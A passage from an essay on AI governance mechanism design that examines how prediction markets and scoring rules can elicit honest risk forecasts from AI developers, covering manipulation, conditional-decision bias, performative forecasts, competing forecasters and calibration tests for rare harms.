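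### Buying a low price

A developer with $100 million to gain from approval can also trade. If the price is 3 cents and K is $1 million, the developer needs $1.10 million in cash to push the price down to 1 cent. If it agrees that the risk is 3%, it expects to lose $13,200 on the bet. For the expected loss to reach $100 million, K would have to be about $7.6 billion, the same as when the body paid the developer directly by the logarithmic rule.

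A market has one defence against manipulation that a score lacks, because other traders can bet against the developer. Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that a manipulator can even make prices more accurate. Informed traders can profit from someone who trades for reasons other than profit, so a manipulator's presence leads more people to do research and trade on it. They also allow for the manipulator's likely bias when they read the price.

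Cancelled trades undermine this defence. If a trader corrects the price from 1 cent back to 3 cents, the body refuses the system and returns everyone's money, so the trader earns nothing and the developer loses nothing on the failed manipulation. If the developer pushes the price down to 0.3 cents, other traders will profit by bringing it back up to 1 cent, but they have no reason to push it higher.

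Even without that problem, other traders may be slow to correct a price. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on Manifold, a website where users bet with a play currency that they could convert into charitable donations. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they chose 817 markets and at random pushed the price up by five percentage points, pushed it down by five points, or left it alone. They then tracked the average gap between the markets they had pushed up and those they had pushed down:

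| Time after the trade | Gap in percentage points | Share of the shock undone |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

Busier markets recovered faster. After a week, traders had undone 33% of the shock in markets with an above-median number of traders, and 17% in the rest. For questions that also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, they had undone 47%, compared with 23% for other questions, although this difference was only weakly significant. An outside estimate probably helps traders recognise a wrong price, but there is unlikely to be one for an unreleased AI system.

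Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars. They moved each price by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. Traders seemed to correct these prices faster, but on each of the six days with complete data, prices were still higher in the markets where the researchers had raised them.

The markets were small, and in the main experiment the researchers left out any that would have cost more than about $2 to move. A large market might resist manipulation better. But the researchers made only one trade in each market, whereas a developer could keep trading. The effect also wouldn't need to last for 60 days, because the developer only needs the price to be low when the body reads it.

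How far a developer can distort the market depends on how much money it has compared with the other traders. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates an election market with one rich, biased trader. The trader moved the price in proportion to its share of the market's capital, and the distortion lasted longer when the others learned slowly or copied the market price. The paper also describes a French trader who bet $45 million on Donald Trump in 2024 and temporarily raised Trump's odds on the betting site Polymarket. An AI developer with $100 million at stake could afford a bet of that size, and few people would have either the money or the knowledge to bet against it.

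*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes a small test of whether a market could work despite a self-interested insider. A user called Tumbles played rock-paper-scissors against a market, which played whichever move had the highest price. Tumbles fixed each move in advance and could bet in the market until 12 hours before the round ended. The market won four games to three, but a player choosing at random would win such a match half the time.

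### When approval is itself a piece of news

Suppose nobody manipulates the price. It then shows how often harm would follow approval, which can differ from how much risk approval would create.

A system's risk might be equally likely to be 0.2% or 3%, for an average of 1.6%. The body plans a final test that will show which it is, and will approve the system only if the risk is 0.2%. Traders know this, and know they get their money back after a refusal, so before the test they value a contract that pays $1 in the event of harm at 0.2 cents. If the body skips the test because of that price, it approves a system with a 1.6% risk, eight times the 0.2% implied by the price.

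The market's estimate of harm can also be too high. If traders think the body would approve the system only under political pressure that would also weaken its monitoring afterwards, they will expect more harm than approval under normal conditions would cause.

*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a 2025 post by the blogger Dynomight, set off a long argument about this. It starts with a company board that asks a market whether firing its chief executive would raise the share price. If traders suspect that the chair has come to hate the chief executive, a firing would confirm it, and they might expect the chair to do other damage to the company. Traders could then bet on a lower share price after a firing, even if the firing itself would help. A user called Anders_H had made the general objection ten years earlier in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*.

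Basing the decision on market prices, so that the motives of a board or a committee no longer matter, can lead to the worse choice. Dynomight shows this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Traders bet on each coin landing heads, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price, and bets on the other are cancelled. Coin A is more likely to land heads, but traders will pay more for B. If somebody finds out that B always lands heads, its price will rise and bets on it will win. Traders who bet on B will get their money back if somebody finds out that it always lands tails, because its price will fall and it won't be flipped.

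Dynomight also proves that no change to the payouts fixes this as long as bets are void below some final price. Traders who disagree only about cases where the bet is void will bid the same amount, by the same reasoning as in Chen and colleagues' proof about experts who disagree only about a refused system.

A Manifold user, Bolton Bailey, then ran the coin market. Under the rules, he would reveal coin B's type a day before the market closed. Traders bid coin B up to about 90%, as Dynomight had predicted. Another user set up extra markets to correct the price, but they made no difference.

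Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that these prices were badly biased but argues that the bias appears only when traders set a price, new information then arrives, and the decision maker acts on it. After Bailey revealed the coin, the closing prices were right. Hanson advises letting people with inside information trade and announcing the decision shortly before making it, so that no new information can arrive between the price and the decision.

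Dynomight had a second version ready, in which the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30 every day. A 1 ends the market, a 2 reveals coin B, and any other number does nothing. The market is equally likely to end before or after the reveal. A contract on coin B is worth about 74 cents, so if the market ends first, the organiser flips B even though A has the better chance. Hanson replies that a decision maker who doesn't know when it will decide should hold a new market each time it might decide, with waiting as one of the options.

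A commenter on Dynomight's post offered a different defence, arguing that the bias mostly affects options the market will reject anyway. In the approval example, suppose the average risk is 1.6% and the price is 1.6 cents. Selling harm contracts at 1.5 cents looks safe, because the seller profits if others discover that the risk is 0.2% and gets a refund if they discover that it is 3%. The price will therefore drift down towards 1 cent. But below 1 cent, the body approves the system even if nobody discovers anything, so selling becomes a losing bet. The price of a refused system is therefore too low, but it stays above 1 cent, so the body still refuses the system.

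The defence works only if decisive news is fairly unlikely to arrive before the decision. If the decision could come at any time, and traders put the chance of news arriving first above 60%, they expect to profit by selling even at slightly less than 1 cent. The body might then approve a system with a 1.6% risk because traders were relying on news that had not arrived.

Hanson seems right about where the bias comes from, and the remedy would suit a committee that sets a date, publishes every test result beforehand and follows the price. A real oversight body would struggle to meet those conditions. If a tester reports a serious flaw an hour after trading closes, officials can't approve the system just because the price was low. They can reopen the market, but traders who expect this will price the harm contract assuming that a late warning would stop the release. Dynomight recommends still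 using such prices but treating them like any other correlation.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that traders' own scattered information is enough to cause the bias, even if the market makes the decision and no official's motives or secrets affect it. Its example is a proposal to build a giant bronze bull in Times Square for half a billion dollars. If traders believe that such a waste gets approved only in good times, they will take approval as a sign that other traders know the economy is strong. They will then expect higher national welfare if the bull is approved, and that expectation gets it approved. The essay doesn't show that traders would settle on this belief, and the example depends on a measure of welfare that mostly reflects things other than the bull. A market on whether one AI system causes a defined harm leaves less room for this bias, though some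 remains if the contract covers harms that also depend on the general state of security.

### Random decisions and prepaid contracts

If some approvals were random, those approvals would give no information about harm, and a trader who corrected a false price would sometimes get paid. But random approvals are dangerous, so Hanson looked for a safer way to randomize. *Decision Selection Bias* suggests that a decision maker could randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept, since failing to make a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one.

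Random refusals don't help an approval body much, because they improve the estimate of what happens after a refusal, which the body already knows. It needs to estimate harm after approval, and for that it would have to randomly approve some systems it would rather refuse.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* adds that manipulating the price is cheap when random decisions are rare. Suppose a body decides by coin toss 1% of the time and lets bets stand only then. In the other 99% of decisions, it cancels the bets but still follows the price four times out of five. A developer that pushes the price in its favour wins approval through the price in 79.2% of all decisions, while a coin toss approves it and leaves its bets standing in only 0.5%. If approval is worth $100 million to the developer, it could lose about $15.8 billion on the bets that stand and still break even on average.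 A developer betting against a rare harm would usually win those bets.

Wang and Pfeiffer address a more practical problem, making sure traders can pay what they owe. When the body decides partly at random and scales up the scores to match, a trader can owe a thousand times the usual amount. In their design, traders pay the full price of their contracts in advance and never get a refund. If the body takes the action named in a contract and the contract's outcome happens, the contract pays $1 divided by the probability of that action. They prove that traders' expected profit is the same as under the scoring rule.

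For a refused system that still has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deployment, a winning contract pays $1,000. A trader who believes the risk is 3% will pay up to 0.001 × 0.03 × $1,000, or 3 cents, for a harm contract. The trader can lose at most 3 cents per contract, but the body would owe $1 billion on a million such contracts if the system were deployed and caused harm.

Traders now have a reason to push the price past the threshold, and a developer whose manipulation fails no longer gets a refund. But the developer's expected loss from moving the price from 3 cents to 1 cent is still $13,200, because prepayment changes how the losses are spread but not their average. The body also still has to deploy a dangerous system when the draw requires it.

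### Markets on harms that take years

Suppose a one-year harm contract costs 2 cents and a trader believes the risk is 1%. The trader can buy a no-harm contract for 98 cents and expect to receive 99, a gain of about 1% over the year. A savings account paying 4% would earn more, so the trader probably won't buy, the price will stay too high, and the body will refuse a system it should have approved.

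Betting that a rare event will happen ties up much less money than betting that it won't, so long waits tend to push up the prices of rare events. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points in markets on the former betting site Intrade that had more than 100 days to run. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, now pay interest on open bets to reduce the problem.

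Few long markets have finished since then, so Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, tested the idea with 400 simulated markets. Ten copies of the language model GPT-5.2 traded in each, half with instructions to tolerate high risk and half medium risk. The event had a true probability of 5% or 95%. Each trader saw 200 random draws with that probability, traded for ten rounds, and could put leftover money into a safe or a risky investment. Maresca varied whether the event was four days or two years away and whether bets earned interest:

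| | Average error in final price | Share of wealth in the market |
|---|---|---|
| Four days, no interest | 2.0 points | 75% |
| Two years, no interest | 2.8 points | 17% |
| Two years, with interest | 2.1 points | 62% |

The longer wait added 0.72 percentage points to the error, whereas theory had predicted roughly six. Interest removed about 83% of the added error. Maresca suggests that part of the larger error in real markets comes from traders knowing less about distant events. The simulation excluded this source of error by giving traders the same evidence in every case.

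Interest looks worth paying, mainly because it attracts money that would make a price harder to manipulate. The simulation is weaker evidence about accuracy in an AI market, because all the traders were the same model and each had 200 relevant observations, which nobody has for a catastrophe that has never happened. Even in the four-day markets, the average error was twice the 1% threshold in the running example. A body might get an answer sooner by settling bets on an early warning sign, but the price would then reflect the chance of the sign rather than of the harm.

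### Who could trade on an unreleased system

Markets work by combining what different people know, but before an AI system is released, only its developer knows most of what is known about it. Outsiders can estimate how often similar systems have caused harm, how criminals have used earlier models and how customers are likely to use the new one, but they can't see which tests the new model failed.

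Hanson would advise letting the developer's staff trade. Outside traders would then fear losing to people who know more, but an automated dealer would keep trading with the staff, so the body would in effect be paying them for their information. But their salaries and shares also depend on approval. If an engineer's trades reveal a 3% risk and the body refuses approval, the market cancels the bets and the engineer earns nothing, whereas approval might have added thousands of dollars to the value of the engineer's shares.

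Staff who bet on harm could also become less keen to prevent it. With K at $1 million, a trader who raises the price from 0.5 cents to 1 cent stands to receive about $693,000 if the system causes harm. Nobody who could leave a flaw unfixed should hold that bet. Officials on the oversight body shouldn't hold it either, because they might be tempted to make whichever decision favors their own bets.

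Outside testers have fewer conflicts, but the market would have to pay for their work. If the price starts at 1 cent and K is $1 million, all the traders together can earn at most about $10,000 from the body after a harmless release. That wouldn't pay for much testing of a frontier model. Raising K to $100 million would raise the limit to about $1 million, but traders would still earn nothing for evidence that led to a refusal. A body with $1 million to spend might learn more by hiring the testers directly and giving them access to the system.

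The closest precedent inside a company is a set of markets that Ford ran in the mid-2000s. The essay on the bronze bull describes them, drawing on a study by Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz. Employees bet on whether customers would like a proposed feature if Ford tested it with them. Features with low and middling prices were far less popular than those prices implied, and no feature that traded below its starting price reached the required level of interest. According to the essay, traders probably took the decision to test a feature as a sign that it was good. But Ford told the researchers that the markets included features it had never shown to customers, and that it might have cancelled those bets, so the records may exaggerate how overoptimistic the prices were.

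Ford changed the markets partway through because paying out would have revealed to traders which features it had tested and how customers had responded. An AI developer would have more to hide, since a public market would show competitors that a system exists, and its price movements could reveal test results before release. A public market might also be illegal in some places. *Robin Hanson on Prediction Markets, Gambling, and the Future of Forecasting* (Jaffee, Puccini and Hanson, 2026) discusses a recent Minnesota law that makes prediction markets a crime. A private market among staff and approved testers would avoid most of these problems, but it would have few traders, and many of them would work for the developer.

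## Forecasts that change the harm they predict

An oversight body may respond to a high risk estimate by requiring safeguards, which lower the risk and make the estimate too high. Researchers call a forecast performative if it changes the probability of the event it predicts. The scoring rules and markets described so far assume that the forecast doesn't affect the risk.

### When no report can be right

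Suppose a system has a 5% risk without extra safeguards and a 0.5% risk with them, and the body requires them whenever the reported risk is above 1%. If the developer reports 5%, the safeguards cut the risk to 0.5%. If the developer reports 0.5%, the extra safeguards aren't required and the risk stays at 5%. Any other report is also wrong, because the resulting risk is always either 5% or 0.5%. This example therefore has no fixed point, which is a forecast that is still accurate once its own effect is counted.

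A scoring rule still makes one report more profitable than the rest. Here is what an assessor with no stake in approval expects under the Brier rule with K at $1 million:

| Report | Safeguards | Resulting risk | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | No | 5% | $49,525 |
| 1% | No | 5% | $49,100 |
| Just above 1% | Yes | 0.5% | $5,000 |
| 5% | Yes | 0.5% | $7,000 |

The assessor reports just above 1%, which is twice the risk with safeguards and a fifth of the risk without them. This estimate is wrong, but the public gets the safeguards. The assessor prefers having safeguards because they make the harm rarer and therefore easier to predict. Even an honest forecaster expects a Brier penalty of Kp(1 − p), which shrinks as p moves away from 50%.

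The same incentive can be deadly when the bad outcome is the predictable one. Hudson describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. The best-scoring prediction for this patient is exactly 70%, which leaves the patient without extra care and is therefore off by 20 percentage points. A prediction just above 70% would get the patient extra care but be off by just over 50 points.

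For rare harms, the effect usually favours safety, but it is too weak to outweigh a developer's stake. In the table, reporting 1% instead of slightly more costs $44,100. A developer would still report 1% if the safeguards cost $10 million.

### Why accuracy scores reward influence

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study the general case, in which a report r leads to a risk f(r). The forecaster can raise its score by matching its report to the risk, or by moving the risk to a level where forecasts score better. For a yes-or-no forecast, if the risk changes smoothly with the report, the best report between 0% and 100% satisfies

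r − f(r) = f′(r) × G′(r) / G″(r)

Here f′ is how fast the risk changes with the report, and G is again the bowl-shaped curve from which the score is built. Its slope G′ is how much the forecaster's payment changes if harm occurs, and G″ is its curvature. The formula resembles the one for a developer facing a gradual approval rule, except that the score itself gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome.

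The report is accurate only if f′ or G′ is zero at that point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper score, there is a case in which the report has limited influence and there is exactly one fixed point, but the forecaster scores higher by reporting something else. They also show that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report has zero probability of being a fixed point (leaving aside reports that rule out an outcome entirely).

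A little influence can badly distort the forecast of a rare harm. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considers a forecast that pulls the true probability some fraction α of the way towards itself. A published warning that an AI system would be useful to criminals might do this by attracting criminals. Under the Brier rule, with α below one half, the forecaster's best report is

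r = p − α(1 − 2p) / (2 − 4α)

or zero if this is negative. Suppose the risk would be 3% if nobody published a forecast, and α is only 5%. The forecaster reports about 0.4%, while the actual risk is still 2.9%. It understates the risk sevenfold to save about $600 in expected penalties at a K of $1 million. Under the logarithmic rule it would report about 2.5%, because that rule punishes errors near zero more heavily.

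The direction of the distortion depends on how people react to the forecast. Chan also models forecasts that make the outcome less certain, as when a candidate's supporters stay home because a forecast calls victory nearly certain. In such cases, forecasters overstate probabilities below 50%. An oversight body therefore can't correct the reports unless it knows how the reports affect the risk.

If there are several fixed points, the forecaster may also make a bad one more likely. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each turn out to be accurate. Under their formula for readers' reactions, a forecaster scored by the Brier rule does best by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the actual probability of a run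 about 95%.

### Scores that bring reports close to a fixed point

One possible remedy, based on the formula for r − f(r), is to choose a curve whose slope is small compared with its curvature. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no forecasts, the body can keep the error as small as it likes by choosing a score this way, if it knows a limit L on how fast the risk can change with the report.

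Their proof uses an exponential curve. A version suited to rare harms has the slope G′(r) = −Ke^(−λr), where a larger λ makes the curve bend more sharply. The slope divided by the curvature is −1/λ everywhere, so the error is at most L/λ. If a one-point change in the report can change the risk by at most half a point (L = 0.5), setting λ to 500 keeps the error within 0.1 percentage points.

But the incentive is then extremely uneven. With λ at 500, the penalty for a small error is about 22,000 times as large at a risk near zero as at a risk of 2%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with this kind of accuracy is uneven in this way, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. They warn that an AI model trained on such a score might forecast poorly where the penalty for error is small.

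The remedy also requires the risk to change gradually with the report, but in the first example it jumps at 1%. The body could create a fixed point by phasing in the safeguards, so that the risk falls evenly from 5% to 0.5% as the report rises from 0.5% to 5%. An assessor paid by a suitable exponential score would then report about 2.75%, the fixed point, and the public would face about that risk. Under the ordinary Brier rule, the assessor would report 5%, which would trigger the full safeguards and leave the risk at 0.5%, so the public would be safer even though the forecast was ten times too high.

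Even the exponential remedy fails when the body wants separate probabilities for three or more outcomes, such as no harm, limited harm and catastrophe. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small in this case, and that when influence is weak, the smallest error the body can guarantee is at least proportional to that influence. Scoring two yes-or-no questions separately doesn't help, because the two scores add up to a proper score for the three outcomes.

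The reason is geometric. With three outcomes, the bowl sits over a triangle of possible forecasts. To keep errors small everywhere, it must bend sharply in every direction relative to its slope. Along a contour line, where the height is constant, it bends sharply only if the contour curves tightly. Every contour would therefore have to be a tiny circle, but nested contours that fill the triangle can't all be tiny.

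Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated the errors under the Brier rule. For yes-or-no forecasts where f is a straight line, the largest error was half the slope for slopes up to 0.5. If a one-point change in the report moved the risk by half a point, the report could be wrong by 25 percentage points. They then generated 1,000 random ways a forecast might influence five outcomes, and 948 gave a result. The average error, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors, was 0.10, and the median was 0.08. Overstating one outcome by seven points and understating another by seven gives an error of about 0.10. The simulated forecasts had a lot of influence, so the averages are weak evidence about a typical risk report, but an error of even one point matters when the threshold is 1%.

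Another approach is to stop rewarding the forecaster for its influence. A company can repeatedly retrain an AI forecaster on the outcomes that followed its last forecasts, treating those outcomes as unaffected by the forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this leads to a fixed point under suitable conditions, and that markets come close to one if each trader has little weight. But if no fixed point exists, retraining never settles. In the first example, the forecasts would alternate between 5% and 0.5% forever.

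Chan suggests paying a flat fee and fining the forecaster if an audit finds that it misreported its belief. Since the fee is the same for every report, the forecaster only has to avoid the fine. This works if larger lies are more likely to be discovered, for example through internal documents. But it requires another way to find out what the forecaster believed, which was the problem the scoring rule was supposed to solve.

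### Asking for one forecast per course of action

The first example is no longer a paradox if the body asks for two forecasts. The developer can report a 5% risk without safeguards and a 0.5% risk with them, and both forecasts stay accurate whichever option the body chooses.

Boeken and colleagues show that for this to be enough, the forecast must affect the outcome only through the action the question specifies. They prove that if the body knows only which things can influence which, and not how, this condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a correct set of forecasts exists.

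Even when the safeguards are specified, publishing a forecast can change the harm it predicts. A published forecast of 5% might attract criminals or make users more careful. The approving body could keep the forecast confidential or ask for separate forecasts for different public reactions. It also has to describe each action precisely. If "release with monitoring" could mean daily or weekly checks, a low forecast might lead officials to choose weekly ones.

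Precise descriptions can produce a very long list of options, but the body doesn't need a forecast for each. Hudson shows that the body can split the options into two groups, ask what would happen if it chose from each group, keep the better group and repeat. It would need about ten comparisons for 1,000 possible packages of safeguards. The proof relies on forecasters who compete with one another.

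Even if a correct answer exists, the forecaster doesn't necessarily have a reason to report it, because the body observes the result of only one action. Boeken and colleagues prove that an ordinary score on the chosen action can reward lying about that action. If honest forecasts would lead the body to choose an option that is hard to predict, and a slightly false forecast would lead it to one that is easy to predict, the forecaster may give the false forecast because it can score better despite the small error. No useful score of this kind is proper for every way the body might choose actions based on forecasts, even if every action always has some chance of being chosen.

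They propose two solutions. The first gives the forecaster a share in the public's payoff plus a reward for accuracy that is too small to change which option the forecaster recommends.

Suppose again that a trouble-free deployment benefits the public by $100 million and a harmful one costs it $9.9 billion. If the safeguards cost nothing, releasing the system with them is worth $50 million on average, refusing it is worth nothing, and releasing it without them loses $400 million. If the body knows that any two options differ by more than $40 million, it can give an assessor a 1% share and add an accuracy bonus of up to $400,000. Recommending the wrong option would cost the assessor more than $400,000 on average, which is more than the bonus could make up.

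The body has to know the size of the gap before it knows the risks, and when the gap is small, the bonus must be tiny. If the choice is between refusing a system and approving it at a risk of 0.99%, the gap is only $1 million, and the bonus can't exceed $10,000. The assessor also has to bear 1% of a $9.9 billion loss if harm occurs.

The second method removes the reward for predictability directly. The expected Brier penalty is Kp(1 − p) + K(p − r)², and only the first part gives the forecaster a reason to prefer a predictable outcome. If the body takes the same action n times and harm follows in a share h of cases, it can charge

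K[(h − r)² − h(1 − h)/(n − 1)]

The correction after the minus sign removes the effect of chance on h, so the average charge is exactly K(p − r)². This method works even if the forecast influences the outcome, as long as an accurate forecast exists. A company with the same AI tool in 1,000 offices could use the method to score forecasts of ordinary faults. But the method needs at least two comparable outcomes for every action the body might take, so it can't score a forecast of a single catastrophe.

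### Scoring two forecasters against each other

Hudson's competition between forecasters, which pays each one its own score minus its rival's, gets rid of the same unwanted term. Under the Brier rule, if the chosen action has risk p and the two forecasters report r₁ and r₂, the first expects

K(p − r₂)² − K(p − r₁)²

The predictability terms cancel. The first forecaster can't control r₂, so it does best by having accurately forecast whatever action the body takes. With more than two forecasters, each receives its own score minus the average of the others'.

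The main theorem assumes all forecasters know the true risks and care only about their scores. If they disagree about an action, the body believes the most favourable forecast, then takes the action that looks best. It is then an equilibrium for everyone to report honestly, meaning nobody gains by changing only their own report. In every equilibrium, the body takes the best action and everyone forecasts that action honestly.

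In the proof, each forecaster can guarantee an expected payment of at least zero by reporting honestly, since no rival can expect a better score. The payments add up to zero, so in equilibrium everyone expects exactly zero. If someone could expect more, the situation therefore isn't an equilibrium.

Suppose the body will release a system either with safeguards, at a risk of 0.5%, or without them, at 5%. If one forecaster claims that the risk without safeguards is 0.1%, the body leaves them out, because it believes the lower estimate. The other forecaster can then report 5% without changing the decision, and profit from the first one's error. If both instead claim that the risk with safeguards is 6%, the body also leaves them out. Either forecaster can then report 0.5%, which makes the body require the safeguards, and expect to gain $3,025 at a K of $1 million. Neither set of false reports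 is stable, so both forecasters must report the risk of the better option honestly.

Forecasters can't gain as a group by colluding, because their payments always add up to zero. Cooperation can help if the body averages the reports instead of believing the most favourable one. Suppose three forecasters all say that the risk with safeguards is 12%. If one corrects this to 0.5%, the average falls only to 8.2%, still above the 5% risk without safeguards. If two correct it, the average falls to 4.3%, and the body requires the safeguards. Hudson proves that averaging works for two forecasters acting separately, and for more than two if groups of them can act together.

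Forecasters who share a stake in approval are much more dangerous. If the risk is 3% and both report 1%, the body approves the system and their scores cancel out, so neither loses money for lying, even if harm occurs. If one reported 3% instead, it would earn an expected $400. But the body would still believe the report of 1% and approve the system, so the forecaster that lied would lose $400 but keep its stake in approval.

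Lying is therefore profitable under the same condition as for a single developer under the Brier rule. For a stake of $100 million, K would again have to be $250 billion. The body could combine competition with Boutilier's compensation, but it would have to know every forecaster's stake and cancel it out.

Unequal information is also a problem for forecasters with no stake. Suppose a well-informed assessor knows that the risk is 3%, while an outsider believes it is 0.5% and says so. If the body uses the lower report, the outsider's mistake gets the system approved. If approval requires both reports to be at or below 1%, the assessor can lower its report to 1%. The body then approves the system, and the assessor expects to win $225 because the outsider's forecast is even further from 3%. An honest report of 3% would lead to a refusal and earn the assessor nothing.

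Hudson leaves the problem of unequal information open but considers it less of a concern if both forecasts come from the same AI model. In one version of the experiments, randomly switching off parts of a network produced two slightly different forecasts, and competition between them still worked. This result doesn't cover a developer competing with an outsider who never saw the test results. Two copies of one model also tend to share blind spots. Either copy could gain by correcting a shared error, but only if it detects the error.

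### Developers who can change the risk after reporting

A developer can change the risk after making its forecast, for example by fixing a flaw or cutting the monitoring it had planned. The Brier rule doesn't reward a developer for making a rare harm more likely, though a common worry is that developers might do this to make their forecasts come true. After a report of 3%, the developer pays $900 if there is no harm and $940,900 if there is, so it wants the risk to be as low as possible. The incentive reverses only for reports above 50%, when harm brings the smaller penalty.

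Some remedies for performative forecasts weaken or reverse this useful incentive. Under the charge based on repeated outcomes, a developer that reported a 3% fault rate does best if the rate is 3%. If the rate is actually 1%, the developer gains by letting more faults happen. Competition creates a similar problem whenever forecasters disagree. If one reports 3% and the other 1%, the first gains $39,200 at the second's expense if harm occurs.

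Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, call a payment rule principal-aligned if it never rewards a participant for making things worse for the person who pays. They warn that a market on terrorist attacks could encourage terrorism, and that a company's market on a product release could encourage sabotage. When the forecast is of harm, a rule is principal-aligned only if its bowl-shaped curve never slopes upward, because on an upward slope the forecaster earns more if harm occurs. The falling exponential curve meets this condition, but the Brier curve slopes upward above 50%.

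Making a rule principal-aligned gets expensive when many people take part. In the earlier example, a trader who raises a market's forecast from 0.5% to 1% stands to receive $693,000 if harm occurs. The body could remove the temptation to cause harm by also paying the trader about $698,000 if no harm occurs. It would have to offer the same to everyone who might make that trade, so 50 traders would cost it about $35 million. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, payments under a principal-aligned rule with n participants must be n times as large, up to a constant factor, as under a rule without this protection. They find a similar result when participants can take only certain actions.

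*Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) points out that the person who pays in this theory only observes what happens and doesn't choose between options. The theory therefore leaves out the developer's interest in approval. It also covers only whether the developer would rather avoid harm, not how much care it takes. Suppose a developer reports a 1% risk, gets approval and could then save $5 million by cutting its monitoring, which would raise the risk to 3%. If K is $1 million, the cut adds about $19,600 to the developer's expected penalty, so the developer goes ahead, although the public loses $200 million on average. A $10 billion penalty for harm would deter the developer if it could pay. Otherwise, the body has to make the monitoring a condition of approval and check that it continues.

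## Harms too rare or too late to score

Scores, penalties and markets all depend on whether harm occurred. For a rare harm, that outcome is weak evidence about the forecast. Suppose an oversight body thinks a system's risk is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. If deployment causes no harm, the probability that the risk is 3% falls only from 50% to 49.5%. Harm would raise it to 75%. After fifty harmless deployments of systems that all carry the same unknown risk, the body should still think there is a 26% chance that the risk is 3%.

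A proper score can deter developers from lying without identifying who lied, but only if the body using it can collect billions of dollars. A body that can't has to judge developers by their records, as bank supervisors judge banks.

### How many deployments expose an understatement

Say the body will accept wrongly accusing 5% of the developers whose risk really is 1%, and wants to catch 80% of those who report 1% when the risk is 3%. The standard sample-size formula gives

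n = (1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97))² / (0.03 − 0.01)²

or about 240 comparable deployments. (The formula is an approximation. By an exact count, the body needs about 260 and should accuse any developer with six or more harms.) Here are the results for other pairs of risks:

| Reported risk | True risk | Comparable deployments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 240 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 63,000 |
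| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2,400 |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 24,000 |

When both risks are a hundred times smaller, the body still has to see about the same number of harms, which takes about a hundred times as many deployments. A company that released ten comparable systems a year would need 24 years to build the record in the top row and 2,400 years for the one in the bottom row.

Small lies about risk are the hardest to detect. Lovén and colleagues prove that the number of observations needed grows at least in proportion to one over the square of the understatement, so detecting a lie half as large takes roughly four times as many observations. An AI agent that asks for permission thousands of times a day could build a long enough record quickly, but a company's major releases are too few and too different from one another to provide one.

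### Hiding dangerous systems in a good average

Even a long record can be misleading. The usual check is calibration, which means that about 1% of the systems the developer gave a 1% risk should have caused harm, and the same match should hold for every other probability it reports.

Suppose a developer has 500 systems that each carry a 0.2% risk of causing harm and 200 that each carry a 3% risk. Honest reports would win approval for only the 500. If the developer instead reports 1% for all 700, the body approves every one, and about seven cause harm, as forecast. The developer gains 200 extra approvals worth $20 billion. The public would have gained $40 billion on average from the safe systems, but it loses that amount on the dangerous ones.

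*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) works out how far an expert who knows the true risks can take this. Over the long run, the expert can merge high-risk and low-risk cases but can't change their average, provided the penalty for failing the calibration test is large enough. In the example, the expert can therefore hide 200 dangerous systems among 500 safe ones, but no more. The paper illustrates merging with a place where the chance of rain is 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. Over ten days, a forecaster who reports those figures passes the test, and so does one who moves them closer together, to 60% and 40%. A forecaster who exaggerates them to 100% and 0% fails.

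A proper score does penalize vagueness. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day. A forecaster who correctly alternates between 100% and 0% and one who always says 50% are both perfectly calibrated, but the first has an average Brier penalty of 0 and the second has one of 0.25. For rare harms, the penalty is tiny. With K at $1 million, reporting 1% for all 700 systems costs the developer about $160 per system, or $112,000 in total.

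The body could sort the systems by features it can see, such as what they do and who uses them, and check calibration within each group. The developer could then hide only the dangers that come from differences the body can't see, but those are the differences the body was asking about.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

A developer can also look calibrated without knowing anything about its own systems. If 1% of past systems caused harm and conditions don't change, the developer can report 1% every time. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster with no knowledge can become calibrated in the long run even if an opponent chooses the outcomes.

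The trick is to choose between forecasts at random. Suppose harm has followed forecasts of 1% more than 1% of the time, and forecasts of 2% less than 2% of the time. The forecaster then picks 1% or 2% at random. If harm occurs, it worsens the forecaster's record if the forecast was 1% and improves it if the forecast was 2%. If no harm occurs, the effects are reversed. With the right odds, the two effects nearly cancel on average whether or not harm occurs, so past errors become a shrinking share of a growing record.

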